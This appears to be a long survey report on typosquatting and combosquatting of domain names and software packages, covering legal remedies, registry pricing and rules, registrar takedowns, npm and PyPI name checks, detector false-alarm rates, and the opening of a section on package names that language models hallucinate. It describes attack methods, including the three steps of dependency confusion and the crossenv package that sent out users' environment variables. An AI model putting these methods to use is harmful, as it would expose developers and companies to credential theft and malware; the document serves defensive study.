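Until 1999 a brand owner who wanted a squatter's domain usually had to rely on ordinary trademark law. Moore and Edelman put the cost at tens of thousands of dollars in lawyers' time per dispute, while the squatter could register another name for tens of dollars. Many squatters were hard to sue because they hid their names and addresses, and those who lost gave up little more than the domain.

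ICANN responded with the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), an arbitration procedure that everyone who buys a .com name agrees to. The complainant has to show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant acted in bad faith. A panel of one or three people decides, and if the complainant wins, the registrar cancels the name or transfers it to the complainant. The panel can't award money.

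Under the US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999, courts can award damages of between $1,000 and $100,000 per name. A brand owner who can't find the squatter can sue the domain itself where its registry or registrar is based. The owner can win only the name in such a suit, so squatters who can't be found still avoid damages.

Between 1999 and August 2009, complainants used the UDRP more than 45,000 times and recovered the names in over 85% of disputes. US courts awarded more than $40 million under the Act in its first decade. Most of that sum seems to come from one case, in which Verizon won $33 million from the registrar OnlineNIC over more than 600 misspellings. The court decided that case by default because OnlineNIC had ignored the proceedings, and default judgments can be hard to collect.

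Months later, Moore and Edelman still found at least 767 typo domains imitating two Verizon sites, and 437 imitating Microsoft, which had also gone to court. They conclude that brands suing individual squatters had neither prevented typosquatting nor discouraged other squatters. The counts show that typosquatting continued, but it is harder to establish that the lawsuits discouraged nobody, because nobody had counted the typo domains imitating these brands beforehand, and without the lawsuits there might have been many more.

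The 45,000 complaints equal less than 5% of the 938,000 typo domains that Moore and Edelman estimated for popular sites in 2009. The share of typo domains that faced a complaint was probably even lower, because the complaints covered every kind of squatting on every brand over ten years.

Filing a complaint still costs much more than registering a name. WIPO, the busiest UDRP provider, charges $1,500 for a complaint about one to five names with a single panelist and $4,000 with three. The lower fee is about 137 times the current wholesale price of a .com name for one year. A brand that puts five names in one complaint pays $300 for each, plus legal fees. For $4,000 WIPO will decide a simple case within a month, which is too slow to stop a phishing page that collects passwords on its first day.

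The number of domain dispute cases has barely changed in recent years. WIPO handled 6,192 in 2023, 6,168 in 2024 and a record 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026) found that decisions across all five providers fell very slightly in 2025, and that WIPO's competitors accounted for about 44% of them. These figures count only the disputes that brand owners thought worth paying for, so they are weak evidence of how many squatted names exist.

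The UDRP does work for a brand that wants one particular name back. In one 2025 case that WIPO describes, the registrant had used the domain to try to divert $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account and nearly succeeded. The $1,500 fee is small compared with that loss. The Act may also deter squatters whom a US court can reach. With minimum damages of $1,000 per name, even a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing a suit would cost the squatter an average of $10 per name a year, about as much as the wholesale fee. Szurdi and colleagues expected a $2.8 million judgment that Facebook won to strongly deter squatters from impersonating brands that can afford to sue, but they thought the UDRP impractical against mass registration.

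Moore and Edelman also say that if a brand pursues a few large owners, squatters adapt, and the names end up spread among many small owners who are harder to find. They say this had already happened to Microsoft and Verizon.

### The end of free trials

Domain tasting depended on a rule that let buyers return a new name within five days and have the registry credit the whole fee. Tasters registered names in bulk, put advertisements on them, watched which ones attracted visitors and returned the rest. In June 2008, buyers registered and returned 15,738,292 .com names, 88% of that month's registrations, while .com gained 2,122,794 names after returns, according to the ICANN mailing list's *ICANN Announcement on Domain Tasting* (2009).

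ICANN raised the cost of returning newly registered names in two steps (ICANN, *The End of Domain Tasting*). Each month, a registrar could still return up to 50 names or 10% of its net new registrations, whichever was greater, for free. It paid 20 cents for each additional return from July 2008, and the registry's full price from April 2009.

| Month | Charge per excess return | Names returned, all generic endings | Names returned, .com |
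|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | none | 17,668,750 | 15,738,292 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 | 2,483,953 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 | 37,519 |

The 20-cent charge alone cut returns by 84% in a month, which shows how little most tasted names earned. Moore and Edelman assumed that Google earned 3.5 cents per visit. At that rate, a name needed six visits in five days to cover the charge, and more once Google and the parking company had taken their shares. If tasters had kept returning .com names at June's pace, they would have paid about $3 million a month in charges, or more than $100 million a month at the full price.

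No other rule change had such a large measured effect. Tasters had few other endings to move to, because the charge applied to nearly all the generic endings at once. The exceptions suggest that they would have moved if they could. The registries for .mobi and .asia got an extra month before they had to charge the full price. Between July 2008 and April 2009, returns rose from 587 to 5,007 under .mobi and from 105 to 616 under .asia, while overall returns fell by 98%. ICANN attributes the high April figures to the delay. In November 2010, ICANN (2010) described the 99.7% fall in returns as sustained.

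The number of returned domains doesn't measure squatting, however, and typosquatting continued after tasting ended. Moore and Edelman's 938,000 typo domains come from a list of sites dated June 2009, after the full price had taken effect. Szurdi and colleagues studied the .com names of March 2013 and estimated that typo domains were still increasing as .com grew. Without free trials, squatters had to pay a year's fee to learn whether a misspelling attracted visitors. That should have discouraged them from trying the less promising ones, but nobody has measured whether it did.

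### One yuan to sixty-nine

China's registry made a much larger price change, but only for its own ending, .cn. For much of 2007 and 2008 it sold .cn names for one yuan (about 15 US cents) and asked for few documents. Spammers bought the names in large numbers. On 14 December 2009 the registry began requiring and checking paper documents, and it restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan (about $10).

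In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domains advertised in spam from November 2009 to March 2010. They combined three collections of spam with a public blacklist, and looked up the registration dates of a sample of 1,000 domains. Spammers almost stopped registering .cn names within days. By mid-January, they were registering names under Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used before, at the old .cn rate.

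Spammers kept advertising .cn sites for another six weeks, probably while they used up names they had bought cheaply, and then switched to .ru within one week in late January. The total volume of spam didn't change.

The price and the identity rules changed on the same day, so the study can't show which of them drove spammers away. It also covers spam domains, most of which don't imitate anyone. But squatters, like spammers, need large numbers of cheap names, so those who don't depend on a particular ending could switch to another just as easily. Squatters who want misspellings of .com addresses have less choice, because people who mistype example.com usually still type .com.

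CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* reports that abuse dropped sharply after the rules changed, but the number of .cn names also fell to fewer than four million. It says the lost registrations were mainly illicit. The total began to recover in 2011, helped by a decision to let individuals register with a personal identity document.

The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists .cn among the most abused endings, although .cn still checks identity. It contrasts .cn with Denmark's .dk, which also checks identity but reports little abuse. How a registry checks identity may therefore matter as much as whether it does, and criminals can also register with stolen identities.

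### Takedowns at one registrar

Liu and colleagues also studied domain suspensions by eNom, one of the largest registrars. In September 2010 eNom agreed to act on illegal online pharmacies that the verification company LegitScript identified among its customers. Of the 1,223 eNom domains they had confirmed as pharmacies advertised in spam, eNom suspended 825, or 67%. Another 57 disappeared from the .com zone file, and 190 stayed active. The owners moved the remaining 151 to other registrars, 100 of them to a single registrar in three days.

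So 72% of the pharmacy names at eNom stopped working. But 47% of the 13,063 pharmacy names at other registrars also disappeared from the zone file before they were due to expire, so the agreement probably accounts for only part of the 72%. The owners lost names they had paid for, whereas spammers in the .cn case could keep using the names they already had.

The effect on the pharmacy trade was small because only 9% of the confirmed pharmacy domains were registered through eNom. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single registry or registrar can do little, and that stricter rules would need to apply worldwide. A takedown also has to happen before the owner stops using the domain, and they cite a study in which domains advertised by one spam network were used for less than six days on average.

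### What attracts phishers to a registrar

Phishing domains cluster at some registrars and under some endings, and ICANN paid for a study of why. For *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) took names from three phishing blocklists covering August 2023 to January 2024. To exclude hacked websites, they kept only names that were blocklisted within 90 days of registration and that a registrar or registry disabled within a month of the listing. This left 14,474 domains for which they knew the seller's prices and services. They collected 73 features, such as discounts, payment methods and identity checks, and tested some of them by opening accounts with invalid contact details.

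Their first model predicts the number of phishing domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. It uses a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient of 0.40 for a one-dollar discount means each extra dollar off goes with about 49% more phishing domains (e^0.40 ≈ 1.49). The second model estimates how likely a given domain is to be a phishing domain and not one of 15,400 apparently harmless domains registered in the same period.

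| Feature | Change in the number of phishing domains | Change in the odds that a domain is for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% | +1.3% |
| Registration price lower by $1 | +6.6% | no significant effect |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% | −19% |

The 49% applies to discounts, although the abstract attributes it to a one-dollar fall in "registration fees". A plain price cut has a much smaller effect.

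Discounts attract ordinary customers too, so a registrar with generous offers sells more names of every kind, including names for phishing. The first model doesn't include a registrar's total sales, so it can't distinguish a registrar that phishers prefer from one that simply sells many names. The second model can, and in it the effect of discounts nearly disappears, while the effect of restrictions shrinks but remains.

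Some of the other results also seem to reflect differences between registrars more than cause and effect. Free encryption certificates are associated with 81% fewer phishing domains, although phishers have good reason to want them. Free web hosting is associated with 88% more. Registrars offered the free certificates with only 235 of the 14,474 domains and the free hosting with only 254, so both figures may reflect something else about a few companies. The fivefold increase at registrars that let programs open accounts or buy names automatically is more plausible, because phishers buy in bulk, but it also comes from the first model.

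Nosyk and colleagues found that the speed of takedowns hardly mattered to phishers' choice of registrar, but the way they selected domains makes this conclusion unsafe. They excluded every domain that nobody disabled within a month, which removes the cases in which a registrar ignored the problem. The remaining domains went down quickly. Those that the researchers reported to registrars stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after listing, and the others for 61. The study can therefore show that phishers don't choose between fast and very fast registrars, but not whether they prefer registrars that never act.

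ICANN reported that nearly half of the phishing names cost $2 or less, and that their average price was $4.71, against $8.62 for harmless names. Cheap first years matter most to phishers, who abandon names within weeks. The owner of a parked misspelling renews it every year, usually without a discount, so a ban on introductory offers would affect phishing combosquats much more than old typo domains.

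A comparison of registrars at one moment also can't show how much phishing a rule prevents. If phishers avoid restricted endings and buy elsewhere, those endings will show 63% fewer phishing domains even if the total stays the same. Spam domains under .cn fell in this way while spammers moved to .ru. Mashood and Nabeel found that ten registrars had sold 59.2% of the attacker-created domains in their 2026 data, and they recommend stricter rules at those ten. But another 4,464 registrars had sold the rest, so attackers would have plenty of alternatives.

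Benjamin and colleagues had met little resistance when they registered names containing a well-known brand, and Nosyk and colleagues got a similar result. They tried to buy two names that added account or login words to Office 365 and Facebook at the 31 registrars in their data, stopping before payment. Two registrars refused, though one of them still accepted such names from an older account. In an automatic description, another registrar recommended the Facebook name for a secure and official login page.

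### Buying and blocking lookalikes

Brands can also register the lookalikes themselves, and the share researchers attribute to them depends on how widely the researchers search. In the 2009 crawl by Moore and Edelman, 4,133 of the typo domains they could classify, or 4.4%, shared name servers with the site they imitated. Another 4,629 forwarded visitors to the right site without a visible affiliate network. Some of those will have belonged to the brand too, so the brands' share was between 4.4% and 9.4%. Szurdi and colleagues, who included misspellings of obscure sites, found that less than 2% led to the intended site. Of the 2.3 million names in the 2024 scan by Wung and colleagues, about 1% belonged to the brand or led to its site.

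These low shares understate the benefit, because brands buy the misspellings that people make most often. In the university traffic studied by Khan and colleagues, brands held far fewer misspellings than outsiders, but the brands' names received about as many visits, and their visitors were much more likely to reach the right site. This is the best evidence that defensive registration helps, though it covers only the names brands chose to buy.

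Sellers of domain services have made stronger claims. Corporation Service Company, a registrar for businesses, claimed in the title of a 2009 publication cited by Moore and Edelman that brand owners could have avoided $220 million in recovery costs by spending $1 million. That $1 million works out to about $22 in registrations for each of the decade's 45,000 disputes. The saving is that large only if owners know in advance which names squatters will choose. Otherwise they have to buy many names that no squatter would have wanted, and renew them every year.

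A large company can afford to register every one-letter misspelling of its name in .com, but there were 1,591 domain endings in July 2024. Covering the misspellings of an eight-letter name under every ending would take almost a million registrations, if every registry sold to the public. ICANN's new application round in 2026 will add more endings. Even within .com, a company can't register every combosquat, because too many words could be added to its name.

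Before adding hundreds of new domain endings in the 2010s, ICANN set up the Trademark Clearinghouse, where a brand can record its trademark once. The brand can then buy the matching name under each new ending before the public can, and anyone else who tries to register that name in the first months of public registration sees a warning. Some registries also sell blocks, which stop anyone from registering a trademark under any of the endings they run, so the brand doesn't have to buy each name.

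Both match the trademark itself, with limited allowance for variants. They would catch a brand's exact name under a new ending, but a combosquat such as example-login would normally pass. Their effect on squatting has not been measured. A count of blocked names would not measure it, because it doesn't show how many of those names squatters would have bought. A squatter blocked under one ending can also register the same name under another.

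### Registrars' duties since April 2024

On 5 April 2024, ICANN changed its contracts with registrars and with the registries of generic domain endings. Registrars must now act promptly to stop or disrupt a domain's use for phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) or spam that spreads any of these, once they have usable evidence of it. The rule does not cover parked misspellings that show advertisements, so it can affect only the minority of lookalikes that are malicious.

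ICANN's own figures show growing activity:

- In the first six months it opened 192 investigations, and the 154 it resolved led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains, according to ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025).
- By 5 December 2025 it had opened 463 investigations and issued four formal notices of breach under the new rules, according to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026).
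- After two years the totals were nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 domains disabled or otherwise dealt with, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

The 25,000 is small compared with the total number of malicious domains. Aaron, Strutt and Rose (2026), in *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20% of New Domain Name...*, found that by mid-May 2026 security companies had blocklisted 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025. They project that the true malicious share may be close to 20%. The 25,000 is only a minimum for what the rules achieved, because registrars also suspend many names without any investigation by ICANN. But at least one in ten new names was still malicious in the second year of the rules.

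Measurements of how registrars respond point to very different levels of success.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse reports that led to action, from ICANN | 84% | 94% (end of 2024) |
| Reports acted on within 24 hours, from DNSRF | 11% (September 2024) | 22% (March 2025) |
| Reports acted on within seven days, from DNSRF | 18% (September 2024) | 48% (March 2025) |

The first row, which has no time limit, comes from *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025) by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch ending .nl. The other rows come from *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) by DNSRF, a research federation that studies the domain name system. DNSRF collected phishing and malware reports from several blocklists and repeatedly checked whether the reported domains still worked. On average, a registry or registrar took eight days to disable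 one.

DNSRF's figures probably understate how well registrars respond to abuse. Its method counts only actions that disable the whole domain, so it misses cases where a web host removes a phishing page. Blocklists also include legitimate sites that criminals have hacked, which a registrar shouldn't disable. Even so, the average of eight days is much longer than the one hour in INFERMAL. Part of the difference must be due to INFERMAL leaving out names that nobody disabled within a month.

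DNSRF measured an improvement, but its measurements start five months after the rules took effect. Without figures from before April 2024, the improvement could be part of a trend that was already under way, and DNSRF says it is too early to credit the rules. It also found that most registrars with at least 50 reported names acted on fewer than 10% of reports within a day. According to research it cites, malicious domains last four to six hours on average, so even a response within a day would often come too late.

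Few complaints to ICANN reach the registrar. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints, 97% of them as invalid, and sent about 475 on to registrars (ICANN, 2026). "Invalid" means that the complaint fell outside what the contracts let ICANN enforce. Compliance staff don't check whether the domain was abusive, so domains in complaints closed as invalid may still have been abusive.

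Abusers could also respond by moving, as spammers did in 2009, most obviously to country-code endings such as .ru, which the rules don't bind. The NetBeacon Institute has measured phishing and malware since May 2022, before the rules changed, and plans to test whether abuse has shifted between registrars or to country-code endings. Its results will be the first proper before-and-after comparison.

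ICANN and its members are already discussing stricter duties. Governments want to re-examine the 15 days that registrars have to verify a buyer's contact details, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a briefing for the GAC, the committee that represents them at ICANN. INFERMAL gives some support for this, since registrars that checked an email address or phone number before the sale had 70% fewer phishing domains, though that figure too may include phishers who went elsewhere.

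Another proposal, described in webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026), would require a registrar that receives an abuse report about one domain to investigate the customer's other domains too. This could reduce squatting more than faster responses to single reports, because some owners hold thousands of lookalikes. Its effect would depend on how many names a squatter keeps in each account, and registrars that let programs open accounts make it easy to spread names across many of them.

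## Collections of malicious packages and tests of package name checks

Registries such as npm and PyPI don't charge for package names, so they can't deter squatters by raising the price, as ICANN did when it ended free trials of domains. They can refuse to register a lookalike name, or remove a malicious package after somebody reports it. Researchers have collected past attacks to learn which names a check would have to refuse. They have also run checks on whole registries to see how many harmless packages the checks flag.

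### The first large collection

For *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues searched security advisories and blogs and found the names of 469 malicious packages. Registries delete such packages, so the researchers looked for copies on old mirrors and in archives. They recovered 174, which attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019.

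Attackers gave 61% of the 174 malicious packages names that imitated those of existing packages. Ohm and colleagues call all of these typosquatting, although some were not misspellings. At least half were no more than one edit from the name they imitated, but pythonkafka was 11 edits from kafka-python. The next most common method was to infect a package that already had users, for example by using a stolen password. The malicious code ran during installation in 56% of the packages.

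The 61% is a share of packages, which can differ a lot from the share of attackers, because an attacker who uploaded 36 lookalikes counts 36 times. Ohm and colleagues sorted 157 of the 174 packages into 21 groups that shared code or depended on one another. With the 17 ungrouped packages, that makes about 38 separate operations. The 61% also gives a hijacked package with a million users the same weight as a single lookalike.

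### The crossenv packages

The largest group had 36 packages. Cross-env is a popular npm tool for setting environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts. In July 2017 somebody published a package called crossenv, without the hyphen. It loaded the real tool, so it seemed to work, but during installation it sent the user's environment variables to the attacker. On a programmer's machine these often include passwords and access keys.

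Ohm and colleagues found that the attacker published 11 of the packages within 15 minutes on 19 July and the other 25 within 30 minutes on 1 August. npm removed them in early August, after a user noticed crossenv, so the first batch was available for about two weeks.

### How long malicious packages stay available

Across the whole collection, an average of 209 days passed between a package's publication and the first public report that it was malicious. The median was 67 days, and the longest was 1,216 days, for an abandoned package that somebody had taken over. These figures cover hijacked packages as well as lookalikes.

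The way the researchers built the collection could bias the figures in either direction. They recovered only 29% of the npm packages on their list, and packages that npm deleted within hours probably left fewer copies on mirrors than those that stayed for months, which would make the typical lifetime look too long. But collections also leave out packages that are still online because nobody has caught them, which makes the typical lifetime look too short.

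Discovering a malicious package can depend on luck. One PyPI package imitated jellyfish, with a capital I in place of one l, and stayed up for almost a year. It was discovered after the attacker published a second lookalike that installed the first. Vu, Pashchenko and colleagues report in *Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem* that it had been downloaded 119 times by then. Mirrors and scanners alone could account for most of those downloads, so a package that stays up for a year may still have few victims.

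Most of PyPI's response times for 2025 were under four hours, but they can't be compared with these figures, because PyPI counts from when a package is reported and Ohm and colleagues counted from when it was published. A fair comparison would need the time from publication to removal for recent packages.

Attackers can also add malware after a package's first release. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, examined 240 malicious lookalikes on npm and estimated that in 13.3% of them the attacker did so five or more days later. A scanner that inspects each package only when it is first released would have missed this malware.

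### How many lookalikes are typing errors

Vu and colleagues listed 35 lookalike packages that attackers published on PyPI between 2016 and 2019. A rule that flags names within two edits of a known package's name would have caught 21 of them. Most of the others added or dropped part of a name, or changed several letters. Vu and colleagues use "combosquatting" for names that rearrange the words of a real one, such as nmap-python for python-nmap, rather than for names that add words to a brand.

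In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) collected 1,232 documented attacks and sorted them into 13 categories by what might confuse the user. Five researchers labelled the same samples separately and revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. The counts below are the paper's figures for its detection rules, except the count for single-letter changes, which is calculated from the paper's percentages. Some attacks count in more than one category.

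| What the attacker changed | Real name → lookalike | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hyphen, dot or underscore | active-support → activesupport | 741 |
| One letter, for no clearer reason | express → experss | about 220 |
| Left out the owner's prefix | @cicada/render → cicada-render | 208 |
| Added a word or number at either end | dateutil → python3-dateutil | 30 |
| Dropped a word | pwdhash → pwd | 11 |
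| Order of the words | python-nmap → nmap-python | 8 |
| Grammatical form | serialize → serializes | 8 |
| Letters that look alike | django → diango | 8 |
| Word with the same meaning | bz2file → bzip | 5 |
| Used a familiar term, with no particular target | applogger-ruby | 5 |
| Familiar word with another meaning | discord.js → discord.app | 4 |
| Spelling that sounds the same | uglify-js → uglyfi.js | 4 |
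| British or American spelling | colorama → colourama | 2 |

Neupane and colleagues conclude that 82% of the 1,232 attacks, or about 1,010, were something other than one-letter typos. Of these, 722 came from a single campaign on RubyGems, in which one attacker generated names by changing punctuation. They put the share without this campaign at 43%, which appears to be a slip. Removing the campaign leaves about 288 of 510 attacks, or 56%, and 43% matches the share that were one-letter typos. A second campaign, on npm, accounts for about 207 of the 288. Without both campaigns, only about 27% of the attacks were something other than one-letter typos.

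The 82% includes attacks that edit distance would have caught, because Neupane and colleagues put an attack in the one-letter category only if no more specific category fitted. Activesupport, diango and colourama, for example, are each one edit away from the real name.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* describes a more recent analysis of 4,309 malicious packages by the security company Sonatype. Sonatype classes only 9% as misspellings and 91% as variants, such as a plausible plugin or helper for a known tool. Because the two shares add up to 100%, the sample includes no hijacked packages and can't represent malicious packages in general. The analysis still suggests that package squatters have moved towards combosquatting, as domain squatters did.

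### Dependency confusion

In dependency confusion, nobody gets the name wrong. Companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. If a company's installer searches both the private and a public registry, it may choose whichever copy has the higher version number. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker learns the name of a private package, for example from a file that the company has published by accident.
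2. The attacker publishes a package with the same name and a very high version number on the public registry.
3. The company's computers fetch the public copy the next time they build the software.

The security researcher Alex Birsan publicised this attack in 2021 after testing it on companies including Apple and Microsoft. It worked at more than 35 large firms and earned him $130,000 in bug bounties, according to Sonatype's *Why are Dependency Confusion Attacks Not Going Away?*.

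A similarity check on the public registry can't prevent this, because the private name, like many hallucinated names, may not resemble any public package. But the company can fix the problem by setting its installer to fetch its private names only from the private registry. SLSA (2024), a project that sets security standards for building software, considers typosquatting harder to prevent. Somebody has to notice the error when a developer adds a package, and tired or hurried developers misread details.

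Attackers or bounty hunters are still looking for companies that haven't made the change. OSV's malware record *MAL-2026-10085* (July 2026) describes a package that sent out the user's name and the computer's name and local network address when installed. From this, whoever published it can learn which companies' build machines fetch the public copy. The package used an install script, and npm has blocked such scripts by default since version 12.

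### What registries check before accepting a name

npm changed its naming rules a few months after the crossenv incident. When somebody proposes a new name, npm removes the punctuation from it and from existing names, and refuses the new one if the results match. Nobody could publish crossenv today, because cross-env without its hyphen is the same string. If RubyGems had had such a rule, the attacker behind the 722 names would have had to find another method.

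The rule applies only to new names. *SpellBound*, the 2020 study of misspelled packages, found both isarray, with 30 million downloads a week, and is-array, with 69,000, on npm. The rule also doesn't block ordinary misspellings.

PyPI applies several checks:

1. It converts the name to lower case and turns every run of hyphens, dots and underscores into one hyphen. Names that become identical count as the same package, so a user who types an underscore for a hyphen still gets the right one.
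2. It removes the punctuation altogether, treats i and l as the digit 1 and o as 0, and refuses the name if the result matches an existing package.
3. It refuses the names of modules that come with Python, and any name on a list that its administrators maintain. They can add the name of a malicious package when they remove it.

Of the 35 lookalikes that Vu and colleagues listed, the second check would have stopped three, including the fake jellyfish package. The ban on Python's own module names would have stopped another three. The other 29, such as mumpy for numpy, would have passed unless an administrator had already banned them. Fixed rules like these give a clear answer at once, without human review. Jiang and colleagues report that npm and PyPI also use edit distance to flag suspicious names.

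Owned prefixes are a stronger protection. On npm, a company can own a scope such as @example, and only its members can publish packages whose names begin with @example/. This also protects private packages if they use the prefix. But scopes are optional, and an attacker can register the same name without the prefix. The npm campaign with about 207 packages imitated packages for Microsoft's Azure cloud this way.

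### Warning the user before installation

*SpellBound*, by Taylor and colleagues, describes a tool that runs on the user's machine and checks the name of every package an installer is about to fetch. If a package has fewer than 15,000 downloads a week and its name resembles that of a more popular package, the tool shows both names with their download counts and lets the user choose whether to continue. It looks for six kinds of resemblance: a repeated letter, a missing letter, two swapped letters, swapped words, a character replaced by a lookalike or by one from a neighbouring key, and an added version number.

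The check by Taylor and colleagues recognised about 60% of the attacks that npm had labelled as typosquatting. Many of the attacks it missed replaced a letter with one from the other side of the keyboard. Taylor and colleagues deliberately left out these changes because few people would make them by accident and checking for them would produce too many warnings. Attackers and ordinary developers had already taken 9,371 of the 17,576 possible three-letter names on npm, so almost every short name is one edit away from many others.

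The tool would have flagged about 0.1% of npm downloads and 0.5% of PyPI downloads. These are not false-alarm rates, because most downloads are of popular packages that the tool never flags. About 3% of all packages would trigger a warning. In 2020, 0.1% of npm downloads was about 18 million a week, and when a download runs on a build server, nobody is there to respond to the warning.

The tool scanned all of npm in 11 minutes and found loadsh, a misspelling of the popular package lodash. It was a non-malicious copy that somebody had apparently published to keep the name away from attackers. But the owner never updated it, so the 63 packages that depended on it were using a version of lodash with a known security flaw. Registering a package name defensively can therefore cause harm if the owner publishes working code under it and doesn't keep that code updated.

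### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Registry staff have to review whatever a detector flags. Suppose a registry receives 3,000 new packages a day, slightly below npm's average growth between April 2022 and January 2025. Suppose also that three of them are malicious and that the detector catches 90% of malicious packages, or 2.7 a day. The number of attacks and the detection rate are invented for illustration. The share of alarms that are real is then

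real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

and the false alarms come from the 2,997 harmless packages.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | 0.6% | 75 hours |
| 1% | 30 | 8% | 5.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3 | 47% | 1 hour |

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless packages still produces eleven false alarms for every true alarm. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, reports false-alarm rates of 15% to 30% for existing PyPI malware detectors. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms a day are likely to start dismissing real ones.

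Neupane and colleagues got a similar result on npm. Their rules flagged 210,741 packages, about 12% of the registry, as possible lookalikes of popular ones. Databases of known malware contained 168 of them, or about one in 1,250. That was three times the rate among unflagged packages, so a confusing name is a real but weak sign of malware.

The researchers also asked 64 people with programming experience how likely they were to confuse pairs of names. The rules for reordered words, grammatical changes and regional spelling did best, and participants rated 77% of the pairs flagged by these rules as potentially confusing. Together the rules flagged only about 4,200 pairs, but just 18 of the 1,232 known attacks belonged to those categories. When Neupane and colleagues reported their findings, npm's staff pointed out that its terms don't forbid confusing names and suggested using the form for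 reporting malware.

### Filters that look beyond the name

Jiang and colleagues' detector, ConfuGuard, first searches for new names that resemble popular ones in spelling or meaning. It then uses other information about the package to discard harmless matches. For example, if two packages have the same maintainer or clearly different purposes, one is unlikely to be an attack on the other. It uses a language model for checks that require reading text, such as whether the description makes sense.

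The final version of *ConfuGuard*, for a 2026 conference, reports that this filter cut false positives from 80% to 28% and took 14 seconds per package. These rates apply only to packages whose names already looked suspicious, so they can't go directly into the table above. If 12% of the 3,000 new packages had suspicious names, the share that the rules of Neupane and colleagues found on npm, the filter would still flag about 100 harmless packages a day.

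Analysts at a security company that uses ConfuGuard have confirmed 630 attacks. According to the 2025 preprint, they reviewed 1,561 alerts in the first three months and accepted 301 as threats. Only 63 of these contained malware. Another 230 contained none, but the analysts judged that their owners might add it later, which is harder to verify. A further 37,266 alerts were still waiting for review, which would take about six years at the same pace.

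False alarms also hurt the owners of the flagged packages. One of the security company's customers complained that ConfuGuard had damaged its reputation by flagging its package. The company added a list of trusted organisations whose packages the detector skips.

Attackers can fake much of the information that such filters use. For example, the false jellyfish package linked to the real project's homepage. *SourceBroken* (2026) found that 7.0% of malicious packages in a recent PyPI sample pointed to somebody else's web address in this way, compared with 4.2% in an older collection. It also found that SourceRank, a widely available quality score for packages, doesn't reliably separate malicious packages from harmless ones.

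*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the contents of the suspicious package, including its size, file list and code, with those of its apparent target. It reports false-alarm rates 11% to 35% lower than those of ConfuGuard and the detector by Neupane and colleagues. The method assumes that a malicious copy will differ noticeably from the original. That is probably true of a small password stealer with a famous name, but Jiang and colleagues describe a Java package that looked identical to the real one except for a hidden instruction that sent the user's login details to the attacker.

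### Copies of AI models and container images

Hugging Face requires every AI model's name to begin with its owner's name, so squatters imitate the owner. ConfuGuard flagged a model from an account called TheBlock that had the same name as a model from TheBloke, which had 92,000 downloads a month. The full names are 38 characters long and differ only in the last two letters of the owner's name. Most people would copy a name that long instead of typing it.

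In the Go programming language, a package's name usually starts with a web address, so a squatter can attack the package by buying a domain. Jiang and colleagues found copies of packages under domains that looked like mirrors of GitHub. The copies contained malware, some of which weakened the encryption of the user's traffic and redirected it to the attacker.

Typing errors still matter for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. People often enter image names by hand. *Exploring the Unchartered Space of Container Registry Typosquatting* (Guannan Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports a 210-day experiment on public registries, which found that human users mistype the names and download the wrong images.

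## Experiments on the names that language models hallucinate

Users sometimes mistype the name of a package or container image, but when a language model writes the install command, they can get a wrong name just by copying the command. Researchers can measure how often this happens without waiting for an attack, by asking a model for thousands of names and looking up each one.

### The standard experiment

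Most studies follow the design of Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It has four steps:

1. The researchers collect coding questions. Spracklen and colleagues took half of theirs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, they gave a language model the descriptions of popular packages and had it turn each one into a request for code.
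2. Each model under test answers every question.
3. The researchers extract the package names from the answers.
4. They compare these names with the registry's list. Any name that isn't on the list counts as hallucinated.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated names divided by the number of all names the model gave.

Extracting the names is the hardest step. The name in a Python import statement often differs from the name of the package it loads. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but import it as sklearn. A researcher who looks up every import name in the registry will therefore count some correct code as hallucinated.

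Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways that did not rely on import statements. They searched the models' answers for install commands, showed each model its own code and asked which packages it needed, and repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. They reasoned that a user whose program fails because of a missing package would ask the model similar questions.

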